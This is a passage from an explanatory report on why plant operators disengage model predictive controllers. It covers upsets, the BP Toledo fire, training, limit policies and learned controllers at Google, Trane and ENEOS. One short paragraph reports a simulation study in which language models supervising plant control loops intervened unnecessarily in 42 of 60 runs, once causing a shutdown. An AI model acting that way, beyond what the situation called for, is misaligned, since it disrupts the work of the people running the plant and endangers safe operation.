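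Lee and See also distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches the automation's abilities, from resolution, which is how much trust changes when those abilities do. In the alarm example, an operator who puts the risk at 1% on every shift is right on average. But 1% is always below the threshold, so this operator never switches the controller off and costs the plant $50,000 per 100 shifts. An operator who recognizes that the risk is 16% after an alarm and almost zero otherwise would cost the plant $6,630.

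## Switching to manual during process upsets

The risk that an MPC will make an expensive move changes from hour to hour and rises most during an upset, when equipment fails or a large disturbance pushes the plant away from its usual conditions. By the cost threshold in the previous section, an operator could be right to leave the controller on all week and then switch it off a minute after a pump fails. Some people who install MPC would agree. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation as saying that MPC "is not designed at all for abnormal situations".

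### Why the model stops applying

Engineers fit an MPC's model to data from tests near normal operation. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that MPC can handle constraints only while this model remains valid. An upset can make the model wrong within minutes, whereas fouling takes months.

Operators often switch to manual because a valve has run out of travel. In the earlier Kårstø example, the controller had to raise both the temperature and the reflux to correct the bottom product. If the reflux valve is already fully open, the reflux can't increase. The higher temperature still corrects the bottom product, but it also raises propane in the top product by about 1 mol%. Controllers usually check for this. Honeywell's patent *Method and apparatus for real time model predictive control operator support*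 calls an MV "wound up" when it is still within its limits but the valve can't physically move further. The controller can leave a wound-up MV out of its plan, but on this column it would then have only one MV to control two products.

When a machine trips, the controller's model still describes a plant with that machine running. The controller usually corrects its forecast by assuming that the latest error will stay constant. Suppose a cooling pump fails and the pressure in a column starts to rise by 0.05 bar a minute. Every minute, the controller raises its forecast by 0.05 bar but still predicts that the pressure will stay flat, although at that rate it will be 0.5 bar higher in ten minutes. A failed sensor makes this worse if the software replaces the reading with its own prediction, which is least reliable during an upset.

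### The cracker that lost half its air

An upset can also reverse the effect of a valve. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), who visited more than five refineries and spent more than a week formally observing operations, describe such a case on a catalytic cracker in *Plant + Control System + Human*. In the cracker's riser, the pipe where oil meets hot catalyst, a temperature control loop adds catalyst when the reading is low. This normally raises the temperature, but after a blower fault halved the air supply, adding catalyst lowered it.

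Suppose the setpoint is 520 °C and the temperature has fallen to 510 °C. Normally each extra 1% of valve opening raises the temperature by 2 °C, but now it lowers it by 1 °C. The loop opens the valve by 5%, which would usually close the gap, and the temperature drops to 505 °C. It then opens the valve by another 7.5%, and the temperature drops to 497.5 °C.

The plant's official procedure told operators to give the loop an abnormally low setpoint. If the operator enters 510 °C at the start, the setpoint matches the reading and the valve stops moving. A setpoint of 490 °C would be too low, because the reading would be 20 °C above it and the loop would start to close the valve. Krebsbach and Musliner call lowering the setpoint the operator's only option, although they also say that operators can set outputs by hand. Putting the loop in manual would also have stopped the valve, but the loop would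 then not have reacted if the temperature later climbed.

This was a basic loop, so switching off an MPC would not have solved the problem. But if an MPC had been supplying the setpoint, the operator would have had to take the loop out of MPC control first, or the MPC would have overwritten the false setpoint on its next cycle.

### From the first alarm to manual control

Krebsbach and Musliner describe APC as all-or-nothing. The operator either has no part in the functions it controls or turns it off and takes charge of everything, so staff typically turn it off in an abnormal situation. Many products are more flexible than this and let operators drop single variables, but doing so one by one takes time that an operator may not have.

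The plant that operators take over is usually close to its limits, because the MPC has been holding it there to increase profit. Suppose a column's cooling pump fails and the pressure starts rising toward 10 bar, where the safety system shuts the column down. An operator who had been running the column by hand at 9 bar would have 20 minutes before the shutdown, but one who takes over from an MPC that was holding it at 9.8 bar would have only four. McCormick calls the extra margin the operator's "safety cushion". Switching the MPC off doesn't restore it, because the loops keep their last setpoints until somebody changes them.

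| Stage | MPC | PID loops | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump fails | Starts to cut steam | Open the cooling valve fully | Sees the first alarms |
| The pressure keeps rising | Continues to cut steam, or sheds | Have no cooling left to add | Looks for the cause |
| Manual control | Off | Hold the last steam and feed rates | Cuts steam and feed |
| Stabilization | Off | Hold the new rates | Starts a standby pump and checks equipment |
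| Re-engagement | Starts from the present rates | Accept setpoints from the MPC again | Resets limits and watches |

The MPC may react correctly but too slowly. If the column's steam flow has to fall from 30 tonnes an hour to 27, an MPC that can cut it by only 0.3 tonnes an hour each minute takes ten minutes. The pressure rises by about 0.25 bar in that time, which would be harmless if it started at 9 bar but would shut the column down if it started at 9.8. An operator using manual control can enter the whole cut at once.

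With advanced control off, the PID loops still hold flows, levels and temperatures where they can, but they don't start a standby pump or decide to reduce production. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor and distillation column with eight basic loops and a separate safety system. Without intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the faults, so this isn't a failure rate for real plants. When AI agents took the operator's place and software checked their actions, three of the four language models cut the stops to between five and eight, so intervention could prevent most of them. In four cases of lost condenser cooling, though, none of the single actions evaluated would have prevented a stop.

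The operator also has much more to do. According to Krebsbach and Musliner, even a minor incident often sets off dozens of alarms, and handling it may take anything from one action to hundreds over several hours. Under this pressure, an operator can type 99 instead of 9 and send a valve from 5% to 99% open. Even if the operator corrects the error immediately, it may disturb the plant for hours. McCormick adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the MVs when the MPC normally does it for them.

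### Switching the controller back on

Suppose the operator has cut the steam to 24 tonnes an hour and the pressure has settled. The MPC's last setpoint was 30. If it restarted from there, the steam would jump by 6 tonnes an hour and could set off a second upset. Bumpless transfer prevents this. While the MPC is off, it keeps reading plant measurements and copies the setpoints the loops are actually using, so it restarts from 24. MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* describes such a jump as a large actuator movement that might be unsafe.

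Bumpless transfer smooths only the MPC's first move. If the optimizer's target is still 30 tonnes, the MPC can return to it in 20 minutes, but with one cooling pump still out, the column can condense the vapour from only 27 tonnes. The MPC would normally stop short of the target as the pressure approached its limit, but its model represents the column with both pumps running. The operator needs to check the limits and targets before switching the MPC back on.

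That is one reason to wait, and a pump can take days to repair. The operator has also regained a safety margin that the MPC would soon use up again. Upsets rarely have a clear end, either. The alarms stop one by one, but the screen doesn't show when to re-engage the controller, and the next shift may inherit a steady plant without knowing why the MPC is off. Colleagues may not raise it either. Krebsbach and Musliner met an operator trainer who recorded operators' procedural mistakes but wouldn't discuss them with those operators for fear of offending them.

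### How often upsets lead to manual control

Published figures are hard to find on how often upsets cause operators to switch off MPC and how long it then stays off. Honeywell's patent says operators disable MPC applications "especially during upset conditions", but it gives no count, and Honeywell was patenting a tool to help with the problem.

A plant could calculate both figures from its own log of mode changes, and the second may matter more. Suppose a unit runs for 700 hours a month and has two upsets of six hours each. If operators switch the MPC off only for the upsets, it is off for 12 hours and the service factor is 98%. If they leave it off for another day each time, it is off for 60 hours, 48 of them after the upsets are over, and the service factor falls to 91%.

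The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities, has studied upsets since the 1990s. It defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance that the control system can't cope with, so that a person has to intervene, as quoted by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents. A disturbance that the MPC handles by itself therefore doesn't count as one. A diagram of the consortium's approach from ARC Advisory Group (2009) likewise assigns normal operation to advanced control, abnormal situations to operators and emergencies to safety systems.

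Honeywell's *Improve safety and performance* (2014) reports the consortium's finding that a disproportionate share of abnormal situations occur during startups, shutdowns and other transitions. MPC is usually off at those times anyway, so it would often be off when something goes wrong even if its absence played no part. This makes it harder to link accidents to controllers being off.

### A level loop in manual at Toledo

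The clearest official case of controller mode contributing to an accident involves a basic loop. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The CSB traced it to the previous evening, when an operator partly closed a drum's water valve to send more water to another unit. With the valve in manual, water built up until it overflowed into the naphtha, a flammable liquid. The level display read only 69% at that point, when the old instrument would have read 100%. The refinery had changed the instrument a few months earlier without telling the operators.

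The water raised the pressure downstream until relief valves opened. One valve vibrated so violently that a drain pipe broke and naphtha escaped. Staff shut down that unit but kept the crude oil tower running, and the tower exceeded its pressure limits 11 times that day. For most of two hours in the afternoon, the level in a drum was above its highest alarm, while the valve that should have emptied it was at or near fully open. Switching that valve between automatic and manual would have made little difference, because it could hardly open any further.

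In the evening the drum filled again. Operators sent the excess to a gas plant that was out of service, and from there it overflowed into the fuel gas system. The two workers released naphtha onto the ground while trying to drain a vessel, and the vapour ignited.

The CSB names this release as the cause of the fire. Closing the valve in manual was only the first step in a long sequence, and the operator had a reason for doing it. The loop would probably have let the water out if it had been in automatic. By the evening, the operators' workload mattered more than the valve. The control system recorded 3,712 alarms in just under 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. A person can respond effectively to no more than about ten in that time. The refinery's new procedure sets pressures at which operators must shut the tower down or circulate oil without fresh feed. The CSB found that this procedure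 would have applied before noon on the day of the fire, which started at 6:46 p.m.

### Switching off early or keeping part of the control on

Operators have good reasons to switch an MPC off at the first sign of serious trouble. Its model may be wrong, its moves may be too small, and it changes the plant while the operator is trying to work out what has happened. The operators ABB's researchers watched returned control to the MPC once the process was steadier, as operators who switch it off early should.

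But full manual control is a lot of work. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) reports a simulator test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. A refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operators had to isolate the plant and find a valve that had stuck open although the screen showed it as closed. In half the runs they had "safe park", software that carries out most of the routine steps and cuts the operator's moves from about 120 to eight.

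With safe park, operators reported less workload and the plant flared less gas. Cutting the alarms from about 250 to five also reduced workload but made little difference to flaring. The researchers counted flared gas only until the operator found the stuck valve, so a lower total may partly mean that the operator found it sooner. The test probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the operators were used to safe park, which their plant had introduced about 20 years earlier.

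Alhazmi's simulations also favour keeping some automatic protection. They compare the Tennessee Eastman process under basic control loops alone with the same process under a fuller scheme, which adds override loops that reduce production near a limit and trims that correct the mix of reactants. The process shut down in 15 of 39 runs with the basic loops alone and in none with the fuller scheme. Alhazmi deliberately included five scenarios in which only the fuller scheme could prevent a shutdown and ran each three times, so the 15 shutdowns don't show how common such upsets are. A fixed set of rules that responded to alarms also prevented all 15, although it identified the cause in only two, so in these cases having the right protection on mattered more than the diagnosis.

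Intervening can also do harm. Alhazmi also had language models supervise the basic loops, and in 60 runs where the loops were sufficient on their own, the models intervened 42 times. One of those interventions shut the plant down. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators, who may be better or worse at holding back.

Neither safe park nor the override loops is MPC, so these results don't show that an MPC should stay on. Boder notes that some products let engineers divide a large controller into sub-controllers, so that an operator can switch off the damaged section and keep the rest. Engineers can also change the controller's priorities. A delayed coker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke, disturbs its own column each time it switches from a full drum to an empty one. Yokogawa recommends that the APC put equipment safety and the material balance ahead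 of the heat balance during the switch. This is a supplier's design advice, and it is easier to follow for a planned event than for a pump failure. *Model Predictive Control for Ethylene Oxide Plant Upset Mitigation* describes simulation tests of whether an MPC can stay within explosion limits when equipment or cooling fails, but its abstract gives no results.

Honeywell's patented tool would advise the operator but leave the decision to them. For example, it checks at every cycle whether all the MVs that could correct a variable are in manual or at a limit. If they are, it suggests relaxing a limit or returning an MV to the controller. This could be bad advice in an upset, because the operator may have set the limit to protect damaged equipment.

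On the column with the failed pump, an operator who switches the MPC off at once has four minutes to cut the steam. If the MPC stays on and keeps cutting steam, the operator has five to six minutes, but if a wrong model makes it add steam, the operator has less than four. Before working through the alarms, the operator can check the steam trend to see whether the MPC is cutting or adding steam.

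## Training, operator involvement and other remedies

An operator cannot learn how a controller behaves in four minutes, so one who knows to check the steam trend must have learned to do so beforehand. Most remedies for disengagement also have to be in place before the trouble starts. Engineers broadly agree on the remedies, but there is much less evidence that they work.

### Asking operators during design

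Boder would start involving operators while the controller is still being designed. Engineers would meet with several shift operators and ask how they run the unit by hand, including which variables they move, which limits they watch and how they relieve a limit once the plant reaches it. These conversations are the best chance to catch a missing constraint, such as flooding on the Kårstø column.

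Operators won't all give the same answers. At Big West Oil's refinery in Utah, the debutanizer often flooded, and results varied with who was running the console, according to a 2025 PTQ article written jointly by the refinery and Imubit, which supplied its new controller. An engineer who interviewed only one of those operators might have copied that person's habits. Some habits shouldn't become constraints. If an operator has always stayed 5 °C below a limit for no reason anyone can remember, writing that margin into the controller clamps its range from the start.

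Big West began with a small application, a debutanizer controller that adjusted only the reboiler's heat and the temperature of the returning reflux. Operators could follow its moves, and the tower ran much better within a day or two.

British Sugar, which had little experience with APC, also chose a single column, at its bioethanol plant. *Small APC, Big Benefits*, by Caws and Boder, explains that the product can take six hours to settle after a change in reflux. Operators had been changing the reflux about once an hour, so they were often reacting to the effects of much earlier changes, and the product oscillated. A controller that can allow for this delay takes over a job that people find difficult. That should help with another of Boder's reasons for disengagement, that the controller doesn't make the operator's life easier.

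### How large to make the controller

Boder sees advantages in several small controllers, as do Forbes and colleagues. In the earlier example of a unit with ten sections, one large controller was on 60% of the time, while ten small ones were each on 95%. But the large controller also coordinates the sections, which may make up for the lost hours. With ten sections, coordination would have to make each hour of operation 59% more valuable. With only two, a joint controller would be on about 90% of the time, and coordination would need to add just over 5%. Under these assumptions, joining two sections can easily be worthwhile, but joining ten seldom will be unless operators can switch off the faulty part and keep the rest running.

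Dennis Cima, who managed process control at Chevron's refining and chemicals business, gave Control Global a more practical rule in 2013. He would put a reactor and the columns after it in one controller if a limit in the columns held back the reactor's feed. *Advantages of "Grey Box" Multivariable Predictive Control for Ethylene Plants* (De Ruiter, 2006) describes a Shell ethylene controller that fits this rule. It covered the whole plant, from the furnaces to the distillation columns, so that it could increase feed to the furnaces while staying within the limits downstream.

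*Crude-unit control system pays off at Louisiana refinery*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes a compromise. One large controller ran the crude and vacuum columns, so that it could optimise for profit under many combinations of active constraints, and a separate controller ran several other columns. None of these accounts compares a large controller with several smaller ones on the same unit, so the choice is still a matter of judgement.

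Simple models also make a controller easier to keep in use. Forbes and colleagues note that many engineers describe each response with just a gain, a delay and a time constant, even if a more complicated model would fit slightly better. An engineer who isn't a control specialist can then see when a gain is, say, twice what it should be, which matters most after the original specialist has left.

### Training every shift

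Suppose five crews take turns running a unit, and one of them missed the training. If that crew always switches the controller off and the next crew switches it straight back on, the service factor can't exceed 80%. If the next crew leaves it off for its own shift too, the limit is 60%.

Boder wants the commissioning engineer to keep a list of every operator and shift. Operators returning from long leave and outside operators who cover the panel for a night are the most likely to be missing from it. He recommends that the engineer sit with each operator at the panel and explain how to switch the controller on and off, change its limits and drop non-critical variables. He considers a day in a classroom with a process simulator useful, but only as a supplement. Cima would make competence with MPC part of operators' certification, which would also cover people who join after the project ends.

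Operators may learn more readily from a colleague than from a visiting engineer. When Conoco installed advanced controls on a catalytic cracker, a senior operator joined the commissioning team. Oil & Gas Journal's *FCCU ADVANCED CONTROLS INCREASE FEED RATE AND COLUMN STABILITY* calls his role crucial to how quickly the other operators accepted the controls. The team also had two process engineers and a systems specialist available almost full-time, which may also have helped. At Big West, senior operators checked the model's predictions before the controller went live.

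Big West later turned its controller models into a training simulator. New operators there used to learn by shadowing someone on shift, so they could learn only what that person knew. On the simulator, they respond to a change in feed rate, a loss of cooling or a shortage of reflux, and compete for the best economic result. Operators had also learned from the debutanizer controller that continuously adjusting several variables at once worked better than making one step change and waiting for a sample, and they began to do this on consoles without the new controller. Operators who have tried coordinated moves themselves will probably find an MPC's moves less strange.

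Operators need to practice handling controller errors as well as plant upsets. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes training for changes of production rate at air separation plants, in which an industrial nonlinear MPC serves as a virtual instructor. The course deliberately introduces three types of trouble with the algorithm, so that operators practice judging its behavior and dealing with accidents it causes. A course in which the controller is always right could make operators more willing to use it, but also less likely to notice when they should switch it off.

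### Fixing faults while the engineers are still there

Forbes and colleagues warn that operators lose confidence in an MPC if engineers don't correct its problems early in commissioning. The trust experiments suggest that this confidence is hard to regain, because an operator who has gone back to manual can't see that the controller has improved.

Statoil tries to find controller faults early. In a 2012 lecture on the company's MPC programme, Strand describes how its engineers tune each controller in simulation and then activate it step by step on the plant. They deliberately push it into different combinations of constraints and adjust the models if necessary. Engineers testing in January can't reproduce August's cooling water temperatures, but they can find many faults before operators have to deal with them alone.

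Running the software as an adviser first is another way to do this. Statoil wrote an optimizer for the catalytic cracker at its Mongstad refinery about 15 years before the lecture, but never let it control the plant, mainly because of problems with prices and discrepancies in the model. Work on a new version started in June 2011. It gave advice from December until the following April, and then took control, so staff had about four months to compare its advice with their own decisions. The planning department also updates the optimizer's prices every week, so it is less likely to push the plant toward outdated goals.

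### Ownership after the project

Cima says that if the developer moves on and the maintenance staff can't handle changes in the process or its objectives, "the MPC gets turned off." Chevron keeps its own specialists for this reason. Kellie Hickey, an engineer at Imubit, argues in PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* that a controller needs a dedicated owner on site. She also says that training operators and giving them someone knowledgeable to call increases uptime, but gives no figures.

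The owner's workload depends on the process. Cima says models for sulfur plants can last ten years and that some of Chevron's hydrogen plants were still using models more than 15 years old. Feeds and products change much more often in catalytic crackers, so a company that divides its engineers' time equally among its controllers will probably neglect the crackers.

Forbes and colleagues note that companies are often vague about who should monitor what. They suggest this division:

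| Who | What they watch | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | service factors and basic loops | daily to weekly |
| Engineers | the controller's models and performance | monthly to quarterly |
| Managers | use of the controller and its financial effect | every three to six months |

Patwardhan and McIntyre, in Oil & Gas Journal, recommend that the control engineer check the controller every day and regularly challenge its limits to see whether it could do more. Operators can clamp a controller and forget about it within three months. But many APC engineers spend most of their week on other work and may not have time for a daily check.

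Monitoring shows that operators have tightened the limits, but not why. Patwardhan and McIntyre point out that the cause may be either poor performance or a lack of training. A plant can find out which by asking operators to pick a reason from a short list whenever they drop a variable, tighten a limit or switch the controller off. If operators mostly report a faulty analyzer for one controller, a technician needs to look at it, whereas if they mostly report not understanding what the controller was doing, they need training or a better display. Operators will answer honestly only if they don't expect to get in trouble for it.

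### Whether to lock the limits

Most plants let operators change the controller's limits. The few that lock them prevent clamping and force engineers to deal with faults, but Boder warns that locking may also discourage good operators from thinking creatively about the active constraints. He thinks the better choice depends on the site and its operators.

Both policies can be expensive. Suppose a controller earns $700 more per shift than manual control. A reflux pump fault takes four shifts to repair, and the reflux has to stay below its usual maximum until then. With open limits, the operator lowers the maximum, and the controller still earns $600 a shift, so the fault costs the plant $400. With locked limits, the operator switches the controller off, and the fault costs $2,800.

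But an operator who lowers a limit may forget to restore it. Each extra shift at the lower limit costs $100, and after 24 of them, or 12 days, the open limits have cost as much as the locked ones. If nobody notices for a year, the loss is about $73,000. Locked limits avoid this only if someone responds when the controller goes off. At a site with no engineer to call, the controller may stay off, which costs $700 a shift.

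If operators can change the limits, what matters is how quickly somebody reviews the changes. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. The tool compares the limits operators have set with those in the controller's technical documentation. It also ranks the active limits by their multipliers, which measure each limit's cost, as in the dryer example. The test case was a column on a catalytic cracker whose MPC handles 47 variables.

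At one point in a 48-hour record, eight of the 58 limits were active, and the tool analyzed seven of them. Four matched the documentation, so the tool advised keeping them. Operators had tightened the other three, and the tool advised restoring them. An operator restored one after 12 hours, and Vargan and colleagues recommend investigating the other two.

The tool ranks limits by cost per unit, so its list may not put the most costly limit first. Two of the tightened limits had the same multiplier, 9,999, but operators had moved one by 1 unit and the other by 10. If the multiplier holds over the whole distance, the larger change costs ten times as much. Values this round may also reflect penalties in the optimization rather than real profit. The tool also plots the estimated loss from each limit over time, which is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

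Vargan and colleagues say the refinery uses the procedure, but not how often operators follow its advice or how much it has earned. The tool also doesn't detect whether a faulty pump is working again. An engineer should therefore ask the operator before restoring a limit, and the reason recorded with the change would shorten that conversation.

### What three companies achieved

Statoil has the most impressive service factor. Strand and Sagli reported an average of about 99% in 2003. The company had 72 installations by August 2007, including 25 each at Kårstø and Mongstad, and about 90 by 2012. Strand's lecture then gave "at least 99%" as the standard for normal operation.

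On a unit that runs for 700 hours a month, a 99% service factor allows only seven hours off. Two six-hour upsets with the controller off, as in the earlier example, would exceed that. Statoil's operators may leave MPC on during most upsets, its units may have few upsets, or the company may not count those hours. Neither the paper's summary nor the lecture defines the service factor, so it isn't clear which.

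The programme combined many of the usual remedies. Site staff and the company's research centre ran each project together. Operators received training before the plant tests and again after the controller went live, and specialists supervised the controller continuously. The only benefit Strand and Sagli credit to the use of internal resources is expertise built up inside the company. An outside contractor, Cybernetica, also helped later or elsewhere. Its *Case Gas processing* describes about 25 MPC applications that its staff and Statoil's implemented together at Statoil's gas plants.

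Operators may also have kept advanced control on partly because they couldn't easily manage without it. According to Cybernetica, it was critical to running the plant without adding control-room resources. The 99% figure doesn't show how much the controllers were allowed to do or how much money they made for the plant. In the lecture's list of project steps, "Benefit evaluation" has a question mark after it.

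Cerestar, a European starch producer, measured production instead. Starting in 1993, it introduced a system called Robust Process Control at eight refineries in six countries. *Robust Process Control at Cerestar's Refineries* reports that average daily throughput rose by 20%, its variation fell by 50%, and the company gained more than $11 million a year. *Incorporating operator-process interactions in process control* (Rajaram and Jaikumar, 2000) develops a related framework that accounts for how operators interact with the process, and applies it to glucose refining.

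Results from eight sites are stronger evidence than results from one, but the system did much more than involve operators. It included a model for reducing downtime when a refinery switched products, and models for optimizing the process and synchronizing flows. Any of these could have raised throughput. The summary of results doesn't include how much of the time operators used the system, so we can't tell from it whether their involvement reduced disengagement.

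At Big West, the most recent of the three, the first controller raised the debutanizer's throughput by 2%. Another helped with diesel, whose flash point (the temperature at which its vapour can ignite) must be above a minimum. Operators had kept it 5 to 10 °F above this minimum because the column often flooded and they didn't fully trust the measurement. After the new controller and its inferential proved consistent, they gradually lowered the target, cutting the unnecessary margin by about 4 to 5 °F.

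This is better evidence of trust than a high service factor would be, because the operators gave up some of their safety margin. But the refinery got new controllers, better inferentials and more training at the same time, and the article doesn't report uptime. Its two authors work for the refinery and the supplier. The controller also learned how to act through reinforcement learning, so the gains may come more from the technology than from how Big West introduced it.

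### What a sound trial would measure

These companies all introduced several changes at once, none reports a comparison group, and people involved in the programmes wrote the accounts. Before-and-after comparisons are also harder to interpret at a site that sets out to revive disused controllers, as Total's Port Arthur refinery in Texas did from 2012. Managers usually start such a programme when use is at its lowest, so use would probably recover somewhat even if the training had no effect.

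A company with many controllers could better measure the effect of training and operator involvement by choosing at random which control rooms get the programme this year and which get it later. All of them would get the same repairs, tuning and monitoring in the meantime, so any difference between the groups would be due to the programme. The company should assign whole control rooms rather than individual consoles because operators at neighbouring consoles talk to each other.

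The trial would have to be fairly large. For the usual standards of 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of controllers needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of utilization between controllers and $\delta$ is the improvement the company wants to detect. If $\sigma$ is 15 percentage points and $\delta$ is 10, each group needs 36 controllers. Statoil's 90 would have been enough. But controllers in the same room share operators, so they provide less independent evidence. With four controllers per room and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 68 controllers, or 17 rooms. Few companies have that many, so several would have to take part and agree on a definition of utilization.

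Service factor shouldn't be the main measure, because training could raise it by making operators reluctant to switch off a bad controller. The trial should record effective utilization against the limits set at commissioning, how close the plant runs to its constraints, and how long the controller stays off after an upset. It should also last at least two years, since many of the reported failures come in the second and third years and some constraints appear only in summer.

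Operators' judgement needs a separate test on a simulator such as the one Ranjan and Kaisare built. Each operator could face twenty situations, with the controller right in ten and wrong in ten. An operator who always leaves the controller on, or always switches it off, would score ten. If the programme works, trained operators should score higher than untrained ones, and their plants should run closer to their limits.

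## Learned controllers that have run real plants

Big West's debutanizer controller is a learned controller, one whose control rule or plant model is a machine-learning model trained on data or in simulation. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, gets a score for each result and gradually favors the actions that score well. Companies have also reported running learned controllers on chemical columns, a crude oil unit and large cooling plants, some for years.

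### How a controller learns to act

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method in detail for two cooling plants. In these plants, chillers cool the water that circulates through a building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes the software reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flows, which together make up the state. It then chooses an action, a set of 12 settings that includes water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The reward is the energy used over the next five minutes with a minus sign, so using less energy scores higher. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

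$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in interval $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose running the cooling tower harder uses an extra 10 kWh now and saves 6 kWh in each of the next two intervals. The move is worthwhile with $\gamma=1$, where the total is −10 + 6 + 6 = +2, but not with $\gamma=0.5$, where it is −10 + 3 + 1.5 = −5.5. Luo's team weighted all rewards in the next 15 minutes equally and ignored later ones, partly because building managers find a fixed period easier to understand than discounting.

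A controller can learn in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, but it may learn the wrong things if the simulator is inaccurate. It can also learn from a plant's records, but these mostly show what happened under the old controller. Luo's team had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records. The old controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its records often predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, without using the settings. The team tested the networks against known effects, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low load. It also cut the number of inputs and eventually trained only on data from the new controller's operation, although it had about ten times as much from the old one.

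Learned controllers fit into a plant in three main ways. A policy can act directly, turning measurements into valve positions or setpoints. A learned model can instead predict the result of each candidate move so that an optimizer can pick the best. This is close to MPC, with a neural network in place of the usual model. In an advisory system, the software only makes suggestions, and operators enter the ones they accept. The term "reinforcement learning" doesn't always indicate which arrangement a plant uses. Luo's controller, for example, has no separate policy network and searches up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step.

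### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's first system only advised operators, who checked its recommendations and carried them out themselves. Google (2016) announced that this software, from its AI company DeepMind, had cut the energy used for cooling its data centres by 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators told the developers they had learned from the software, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the same savings were possible without the manual work.

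The later system makes the changes itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software rejects actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against limits the operators set. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action again. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over.

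Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They attribute the rise to more training data, but their graph shows a rolling twelve-month average, so older months dropping out may explain part of it. They also measure the improvement against past performance, so weather and other changes at the sites could have affected it.

Google deliberately gave the direct controller narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen them later. The limits may partly explain why the 30% is lower than the 40% announced for the advisory system, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Gamble and Gao don't say how wide the limits were or how often operators left AI control. They quote one operator who was impressed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

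Sources disagree on whether Google's controller counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Gamble and Gao's description suggests that Google's controller is a learned model inside an optimizer.

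### Two buildings on alternate days

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, which supplies building controls, to test the approach on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The fixed schedule avoids the bias that upsets introduce into ordinary on/off comparisons.

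The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. Trane had improved its rules before the test, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger. However, the controller saved less on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was already close to full capacity. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a whole summer could be smaller.

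The controller uses ten networks and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. For example, they might predict that one group of settings will use 400 kW with a standard deviation of 5, and another 390 kW with a standard deviation of 20. The software normally adds the standard deviation as a penalty, which gives 405 and 410, so it chooses the first group. About 5% of the time it subtracts the standard deviation instead, which gives 395 and 370, so it chooses the second. It does this because trying uncertain settings produces useful training data. At 288 decisions a day, it runs about 14 of these experiments, which an operator can't distinguish from ordinary moves unless the screen marks them.

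Some ordinary moves also look wrong. In one case the water supplied to the building had to be 45 °F or colder, but the controller set a chiller to 47 °F. That chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the water left at 45 °F. The controller had learned this offset from the data. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would make the water 2 °F too warm until the controller adjusted.

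The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on measurements. Building managers had never needed to write their limits down so precisely, and some combinations left the controller with no permitted action. Other limits were so tight that even Trane's rules broke them. The researchers found several of these unintended restrictions by noticing that Trane's rules led to good actions the learned controller wasn't allowed to take, and Trane helped relax them.

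A Trane operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. Control went back to the rules if the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and staff at either company could also disable it if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After that, someone at Trane had to switch it on again. Luo and colleagues mention that the controller was sometimes "kicked out", which helped them find faulty data, but they don't say how often or for how long.

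### A butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The longest reported use of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant seems to be at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly part of the chemical company JSR. The plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators of one column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The plant had tried and failed to automate this with its basic controls and APC.

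ENEOS Materials chose the column for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, explains in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company didn't want to replace PID loops or APC that already worked well. ENEOS worked with Yokogawa, a control supplier that had developed the learning algorithm with a Japanese university.

The controller first learned on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then examined its behavior and retrained it if they couldn't explain its moves or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. Sakura says this long review helped them understand and trust the controller. According to *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's industry ministry (METI), the two companies also held a workshop for everyone involved and answered staff's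 concerns one by one, including whether the new way of working would affect product quality.

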